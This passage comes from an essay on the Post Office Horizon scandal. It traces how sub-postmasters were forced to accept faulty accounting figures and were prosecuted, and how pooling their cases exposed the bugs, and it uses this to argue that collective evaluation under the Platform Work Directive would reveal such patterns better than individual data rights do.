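Guilty pleas like hers also made the system look right, as Sandra C.'s punctuality course did for Shipt. To keep trading, sub-postmasters had to accept Horizon's figures at the end of each accounting period, and they could not register a dispute in the system. Many covered the shortfalls with their own money. Anyone who later checked the books would have seen a debt that the sub-postmaster had apparently acknowledged and paid.

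The Post Office also had an incentive to defend Horizon. It was the supposed victim, the investigator, the prosecutor and the creditor that collected the money. Admitting that Horizon was faulty in one case would have called all the others into question. After a jury convicted Seema Misra, a pregnant sub-postmaster who was sent to prison in 2010, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would deter others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". In 2013 an outside barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but the Court of Appeal didn't quash Hamilton's and Misra's convictions until 2021.

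Sub-postmasters made progress only when they compared cases. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them in 2009, and 555 later sued together. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's error log. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs could have caused the shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust.

One sub-postmaster's records could hardly have revealed a bug, because an unexplained shortfall looks like theft or carelessness until the same thing turns up in dozens of branches. SB 947 entitles a dismissed employee to a description of "the employee's own data", which is roughly what each sub-postmaster had. The Platform Work Directive's regular evaluations, which involve workers' representatives, would have been more likely to reveal the pattern.
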